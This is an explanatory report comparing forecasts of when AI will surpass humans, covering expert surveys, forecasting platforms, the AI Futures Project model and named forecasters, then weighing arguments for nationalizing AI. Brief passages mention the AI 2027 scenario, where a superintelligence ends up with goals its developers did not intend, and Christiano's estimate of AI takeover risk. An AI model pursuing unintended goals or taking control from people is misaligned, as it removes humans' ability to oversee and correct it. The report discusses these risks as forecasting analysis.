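The estimate describes a single pace, 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, so it doesn't show that the pace is still increasing. The jump from sixfold to twelvefold in employees' reports doesn't necessarily mean further acceleration either, because by Cotra's reasoning the uplift has to grow even to keep the pace constant. The most direct support for continuing acceleration is METR's statement that some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, which it lists among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

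## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" is early 2027, and OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Surveys of the wider field mostly give later dates, some of them decades later.

### The current forecasts

AI Impacts runs the largest survey. Portfolio reports that for the newest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI research venues. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026.

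The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is about a single system that can pass for human in a text chat, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a harder chat test and adds a robotics test, assembling a model car.

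| Who answered, and when | Milestone | 50% chance by | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | In the 2023 round, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts: researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | In the 2023 round, 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
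| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition | – |
| Metaculus: about 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 | First weakly general AI | September 2027 | 25% by September 2026, 75% by November 2029 |
| Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |

The newest of these forecasts are from October 26, 2026, so they all predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic.

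Metaculus is the only large source with a question about superintelligence. Its 357 forecasters give a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a middle range of 8 to 117 months. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the platform's date for the first general AI. This order may be wrong, because different people answered the two questions and adding medians is only a rough method. But it could also be right, because the general AI question requires a system to assemble a model car, which a superintelligence might still be unable to do.

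A smaller survey gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. About 6% said superintelligence already exists, so some respondents probably use these terms loosely.

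### Why the dates are later than the companies'

Part of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform very good lawyers, accountants and teachers, so a single occupation in which AI lags would delay that milestone. An AI could automate AI research without meeting this requirement. The institute's question also depends on most panelists agreeing that a system qualifies, which experts could dispute for years.

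Some of the answers are also old, dating from December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out. AI Impacts' respondents have given an earlier date in every round: 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The latest change was five years in about 14 months. At that rate, a survey in November 2026 would give a date around 2034, though one interval is a weak basis for a trend. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

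The wording of the question matters more than either of these. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions, as *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* explains, so the 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 can't come from asking different kinds of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told both groups to ignore adoption, so this explanation works only if many respondents disregarded the instructions.

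A more likely reason is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a long list of small jobs that AI is already learning to do, while "every occupation" may suggest a surgeon's or plumber's whole working day. The gap between the answers has shrunk from about 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still nearly four times the 15 years between the survey's date of 2042 and Anthropic's date of 2027.

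Even for one question, a single date leaves out much of the uncertainty. Adamczewski suggests reporting a range for the 2023 survey instead, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also varied the form of the answer, asking some respondents for the year matching a given probability and others for the probability by a given year.

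In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) raised another objection, that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI.

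The panel's newer answers are also hard to reconcile. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% times 25%). Part of the difference may be that a minority gave very high numbers, which would pull the average above the median. The experts may also think that AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

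Better wording wouldn't remove all the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but those in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies.

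Researchers at AI companies may know more than outsiders because they use models that nobody else has seen. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join an AI company, and they benefit if investors share their view. Their forecasts should therefore be judged more by the accuracy of their past predictions than by where they work.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

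His formal forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. Three of the results fell within the range he had given, and the two misses were both far too slow:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026. AI reached 53% a year early.

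Most other forecasters on the panel had expected even less on both tests. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, but low scores tend to grow by a similar multiple instead. For example, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% would tend to double again to 8% rather than rise two points to 6%.

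Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only a little. He says that if they predicted something within six months, it usually made sense to expect it in six to 18 months. But 18 months is three times as long as six. At the same ratio, something a leader expects in two years could take six years, a large difference for a government deciding whether to act.

The scoring has several weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to score, graded his own, and relied partly on statements from March 2025 that he hadn't meant as formal predictions. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all test mathematics or software skills, so the three misses may all reflect the same surprise.

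Todd also published before many of the deadlines, which makes forecasts look too slow. If AI scores 21% in June, a forecast of 20% for December is already too low, but nobody can call a forecast of 100% too high until December. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be such an overestimate.

However, the Forecasting Research Institute's own data support his main conclusion. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its spring survey, experts predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

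The same experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters put that date at 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in late 2026, and at the slower pace since 2019, in early 2027. Unless progress on METR's tasks slows sharply, the experts' date is about three years too late.

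The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came 28 years before the survey's median date, though a mathematician steered the AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were less far off, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

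### Forecasts that were about right

Other forecasts had much smaller errors than the ones Todd describes. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters also did well on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Their forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. None of these results suggests that forecasters overestimated progress.

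Older forecasts had mixed results too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions 352 AI researchers made about 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

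Metaculus forecasters also pushed their dates for general AI back while AI was beating expectations on benchmarks.

| Time of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median date in a forecast can move later simply because time passes without the event happening. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. By October 2025 no system had met the criteria, which ruled out the earliest 25% of that forecast. This alone would have moved the median to the old 62.5% mark, around early 2028. The actual median was October 2027, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about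 this milestone even though their median was ten months later than before.

That correction doesn't fully explain the later dates for general AI. It would have moved the median from April 2030 to about 2031, but by October 2025 the median was June 2033. Forecasters had become more pessimistic about the harder milestone, even though AI had done better than expected in mathematics and programming that year.

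Metaculus forecasters reversed most of this change between July and October 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced hundreds of mathematical results. Their October forecast puts the arrival of general AI only seven months later than their February 2025 forecast did. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore hard to apply to them, since their forecast ended up close to where it started after 20 months of rapid progress.

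### From benchmarks to superintelligence

How much earlier the survey dates should be depends on whether forecasters who underestimated past AI progress are also underestimating progress toward harder milestones. If AI reaches AGI twice as fast as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become 12, and the date moves to 2038. On FrontierMath, AI progressed at least four times as fast as Todd expected, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Dividing the 24 years by four would move the date to 2032.

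Applying the FrontierMath factor to AGI probably goes too far, because progress has sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming, while AGI depends on the occupations where progress is slowest. Experts' forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late, but that doesn't show they are wrong about when AI will be able to run a construction project or negotiate a treaty. They were also roughly right about GDP and employment, though those depend on how widely AI is adopted as well as on what it can do.

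The errors matter mainly because AI research relies on programming and mathematics. If forecasters underestimate AI's progress in those skills, they probably also underestimate how soon AI will speed up its own development, and faster research would bring the other milestones forward. Most of the survey answers also predate good evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic.

Median AGI forecasts in the 2040s are therefore probably too late, and a date in the 2030s would fit the forecasters' record better. The record doesn't justify a date as early as 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. It is even less informative about when AI will outperform organizations, because none of these surveys or platforms included that question.

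## Forecasts from models and from named forecasters

The AI Futures Project publishes a mathematical model of AI progress and lets anyone change its inputs, so readers can see which assumptions lead to a date as early as 2027. Survey respondents, by contrast, rarely have to show how they arrived at a date.

### How the model produces a date

The model tracks effective compute (training compute times software efficiency). As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks until it reaches the automated-coder milestone. AI's research taste also improves, so each experiment produces more progress. Both changes speed up software development, which raises effective compute again. The group adds projections of computing power and human staff, then runs the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates for each milestone.

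One of the most uncertain inputs is how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The group originally estimated this from METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. In its simplest form,

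u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. The formula doubles only the part above 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, estimated that the uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For the part above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

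That date is sensitive to the inputs. A doubling time of about 3.5 months, the group's corrected figure from surveys of Anthropic's employees, would bring it forward to November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, would delay it to spring 2030.

The horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates. This is weak evidence that the dates are right, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment, though Kokotajlo took it as a reason for more confidence. In April, for example, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo now thought an automated coder needed an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored inputs that fit its existing views.

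The model leaves out some things that could make progress faster or slower. It doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design and production, and it assumes that data will improve as fast as algorithms. The forecasters therefore adjust its results by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown errors.

### The November update

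On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues said that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

They interpret METR's assessment as showing that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier pace. (If the overall pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.) They then estimate in several ways when a SAR will arrive.

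| Method | Assumption | SAR arrives | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | Automation continues to speed up research | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | Progress stays at its recent pace | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | The measured speed-up; for December, also Anthropic employees' reports |
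| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 | Theory of the feedback loop |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | The trend continues | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own ratings |
| Extrapolation of labor uplift | Uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 | Anthropic employees' reports |

These methods are less independent than they look. The research-taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the full model, and most of the other evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic was only catching up with its competitors, or if its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would move later.

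The February date is the most fragile. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Matching METR's estimate therefore means keeping fewer than 1 in 25 runs, all with unusual inputs. In the typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

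Evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. According to Halstead, early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But Kirgis and colleagues found that agents running on an older model showed poor taste on open-ended questions.

When a model gives a measurement less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mainly blame their model, though they could not confidently say where it went wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the 80% of it attributed to AI would be a factor of 1.24. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a result that low would have fitted his forecast.

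About a week after the update, OpenAI published research on its own models. It found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, Mother Jones reports. This makes it less likely that every leading company has sped up as much as Anthropic, though the forecast would come true if just one company had a SAR.

### The group's record

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which a fictional American company automates its research and, by the end of 2027, ends up with a superintelligence whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Some details were always unlikely. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put the chance that AI would develop the kind of goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20% (AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The scenario is therefore more useful as a test of the group's views on the pace of progress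 than as a prediction of every event.

The forecasters' median dates have moved in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder, slightly harder than an automated coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
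| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had slipped by a year before AI 2027 was published, but the group kept the story in 2027, his most likely year. When the group released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles contained substantial errors. Some had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one, which made the delay look longer than it was.

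The new model did, however, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project said a major reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. If METR's estimate is right, AI Futures Project revised that assumption in the wrong direction.

The group also compares events with the predictions in *AI 2027*. In April 2026, it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as predicted. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data center construction. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80%, and one of the forecasters later replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

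By August, the overall grade had risen to 70–90%. The group had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group considered a miss. But the group judged the story about right on how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones, which was roughly six months.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate puts AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although this had been the part of the scenario furthest behind in spring. Progress may have changed that quickly, but the spring figure was the group's own estimate and METR's came from inside a company, so some of the jump probably comes from the change in evidence. Naam finds that on real work, by contrast, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time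 grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* would predict.

### What a changing forecast is worth

A forecast should change when new evidence appears. But if a forecaster's predicted dates always moved in the same direction, people could predict the next revision, and the forecaster should have made it already. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so their revisions don't follow this pattern.

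The forecasters' medians have still moved too much to be treated as precise. Over 19 months, Kokotajlo's ranged from 2027 to late 2029 and Lifland's from 2027 to early 2032, even without adjusting for the different milestones. Another surprising report could move them just as far in either direction. Zvi thinks in *AI #194* that there was "too much updating" after METR's report, although some people were catching up on evidence they should have considered earlier.

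Events in 2027 will test these forecasts, but not decisively. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027 and a skeptic gives 10%. If none arrives, the odds that the first forecaster has the better view should fall by half, because the first gave that outcome a 45% chance and the skeptic gave it 90%. If a SAR does arrive, those odds should rise 5.5-fold. If 2027 passes without a SAR, the AI Futures Project should therefore lose some credibility, but that wouldn't prove the group wrong.

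If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, the forecast's main condition fails and nobody can score it. The condition also excludes such decisions, which are what AI forecasters are worst at predicting. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews predictions that Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Most of the technical predictions came true, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. The group's dates are therefore better evidence of what AI companies could build than of what they will build.

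### Other forecasters

In a November interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gives his forecasts as a private citizen.

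Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover, in which people could no longer stop AI systems from running the world, closer to 10% than 1% over the next year. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supports a particular number, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Someone could accept his date for superintelligence and still think a takeover much less likely.

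He expects rapid progress partly because of recent advances in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning changed as suddenly. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it than in automating mathematics. Computing power could be a serious obstacle, because machine learning research, unlike a proof, can require waiting for a training run.

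In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that a feedback loop based on better software alone will start in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's central estimate of λ/β from his research on computer chess is also too low for the loop to accelerate. His median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo calls full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data, to disappear quickly afterwards.

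Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. People can agree about near-term progress and still disagree about when AI will match humans at everything. According to Epoch AI, for example, Lifland and Mechanize, a startup that Erdil co-founded, differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward HLMI.

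Zvi's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano and Erdil, predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he also says he has argued for a year and a half that current AI's limited ability to learn makes it less productive.

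Leaders of AI companies mostly give early dates. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, gave one of the earliest, expecting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research had already judged this unlikely, and METR's finding that Claude still mostly assists human researchers makes it look even less likely.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business site Inc. Russia. The site links the change to recent scientific results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but doesn't define AGI. Legg has previously used "minimal AGI" for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. If he means that here, he could still expect AI that beats top experts to arrive much later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI had about an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade.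 His definition is more demanding than minimal AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, including scientific creativity.

Two well-known skeptics are harder to compare. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, but he said this before any of the AI results of 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His claim is about the present, so someone could agree with him and still expect AGI in 2027.

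### Interests, selection and real disagreements

Amodei, Hassabis and Legg help lead companies that benefit when investors and recruits expect powerful AI soon. But a forecaster's employer doesn't determine the forecast. Erdil works for the same company as Legg and expects slower progress, and Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until the companies' security improves.

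Selection may distort the overall picture more. People who expect AI to be dangerous soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting AI, and their warnings attract attention. They also influence one another. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world, in which Christiano and Cotra are married. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's forecast. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

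The last column of the table compares each forecast with that of Lifland and colleagues. A dash means that the forecaster isn't known to have attached a condition.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Method | Disagreement or definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR; TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Model, extrapolations and judgment | – |
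| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1/3 by November 2027 | No slowdown | Judgment | Little disagreement |
| Zvi | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown | Judgment | Small disagreement about the same milestone |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | – | Company forecast | Disagreement: earlier, for a milestone close to TED-AI |
| Legg | AGI, probably "minimal" | 65% before 2028 | – | Judgment | Probably a difference in definition |
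| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | – | Judgment | Compatible, since TED-AI could arrive in 2028 or 2029 |
| Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | About 50% by 2030 | – | Judgment | Some of both |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert; full automation | About 20% before 2029; median of 2040 | – | Judgment about the feedback loop | Disagreement about experts; full automation is also a broader milestone |
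| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | – | Judgment, October 2025 | Disagreement, but on older evidence |
| Marcus | AGI | No date; denies that GPT-6 Astra qualifies | – | Criticism of current systems | Mostly definition |

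## What the case for nationalization takes from the assumption

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades, so it matters how much of the case for nationalization depends on them. One way to find out is to suppose that AI keeps getting more useful but never outperforms a well-run organization. Some arguments for nationalization then fail, and those that survive may support something milder than a government takeover, such as a tax or a security rule.

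### A lasting lead

The argument that depends most on the assumption is the one The Liberty Pear calls "superiority". It has five steps:

- Someone will build superintelligence.
- Whoever builds it can control it.
- The first to build it can immediately lock everyone else out, so the lead is permanent.
- Only a body that answers to voters should have that much power.
- Pooling talent and money under the government gives the public the best chance of being first.

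Without the assumption, the first step is false and the third is no longer convincing. Leads in today's AI are short. The AI Futures Project judged that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months.

Even if the assumption holds, a lead might not last, so the superiority argument depends on progress accelerating. In the feedback model described earlier, the first doubling of software quality takes six months, so a six-month lead initially makes the leader's software twice as good as its rival's. After five doublings, the same lead makes it more than four times as good if each doubling is faster than the last (λ = 1.2), but less than 30% better if each is slower (λ = 0.7).

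The Liberty Pear supports the last step with the Manhattan Project, the space race and the breaking of the Enigma cipher, which it describes as centralized, publicly funded efforts under government control. But DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium production site, and private contractors built the Apollo spacecraft. These precedents support government funding and direction more than government ownership of companies.

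Some people in the industry are sympathetic to nationalization. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

### Theft by foreign governments

A second argument is that private companies can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired after he criticized its security, popularized this argument in June 2024 with his manifesto *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade, and that once security agencies understood what was at stake, they would consider everything from locking down the laboratories to nationalizing the research. Later that year, the US-China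 Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

Harris and Harris (2025) give a more detailed version in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Both work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They worry that when an American company gets close to superintelligence, China will copy its work and sabotage the rest, and Chinese companies will then develop superintelligence themselves. They argue that the United States has no lead until its laboratories are secure.

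Much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the report are redacted, so readers can't check whether the evidence supports "almost certainly." But some cases are public, including a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets.

Without the assumption, a stolen model would save a rival months of work but wouldn't give it a permanent advantage. Theft would still matter, because Harris and Harris say that current models already have meaningful abilities in cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. But a government can help protect a model without owning the company that made it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing models without government assistance. A government could give that assistance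 to a private company, or make tighter security a condition of doing business. Harris and Harris leave open whether to nationalize the laboratories or hire them as contractors, and they recommend steps that don't require a national project.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from the government-run Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Higdon argues in *The CEO and the Spy* that Nvidia's investigation of its chief executive's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy shows the danger of leaving AI to private companies. Yet by Higdon's account, the Trump administration let the executive take part in talks with China even though it knew US intelligence had suspicions, so public officials failed too.

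### Jobs, corporate power and waste

The Liberty Pear's other three arguments mostly hold without the assumption. The labor argument is that companies trained AI on the work of billions of people without paying them, and that the gains from automation go to owners while wages fall behind. The first claim is about something companies have already done. The second could come true long before AI outperforms an organization, since an AI that does a third of an office's work can already put people out of work.

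However, a government laboratory's AI would replace workers too, so nationalization would help them only if the government shared the proceeds. It is also unclear why the US government should own something made from the whole world's writing. The Liberty Pear concedes this and treats national ownership as a first step towards global ownership.

The argument about corporate power begins with a long list of abuses, from leaded gasoline to deepfakes. The Liberty Pear argues that the federal government would be easier to hold to account than companies, because the Bill of Rights limits what it can do and the Freedom of Information Act lets citizens request its records. But that act exempts classified information, so if the laboratory were as secret as Harris and Harris want, the public would see little of its work.

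The government itself can also push to remove limits on AI. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company didn't accept the military's terms by a Friday deadline. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* adds that defense officials also suggested treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which would have lost it other business. Anthropic was prepared to give up a $200 million contract rather than drop its limits, but a federal laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse.

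The third argument is that rival companies waste chips and electricity by training similar models on similar data. If four companies each spend $10 billion on nearly identical training runs, merging the runs could save up to $30 billion. The assumption weakens this argument, because if the resulting AI could outperform every organization on Earth, $30 billion is a small price for separate teams that might catch one another's mistakes.

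### A public share of the profits

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that he expects the shares to be worth nearly $7 trillion. A fund would hold them and pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered harmful.

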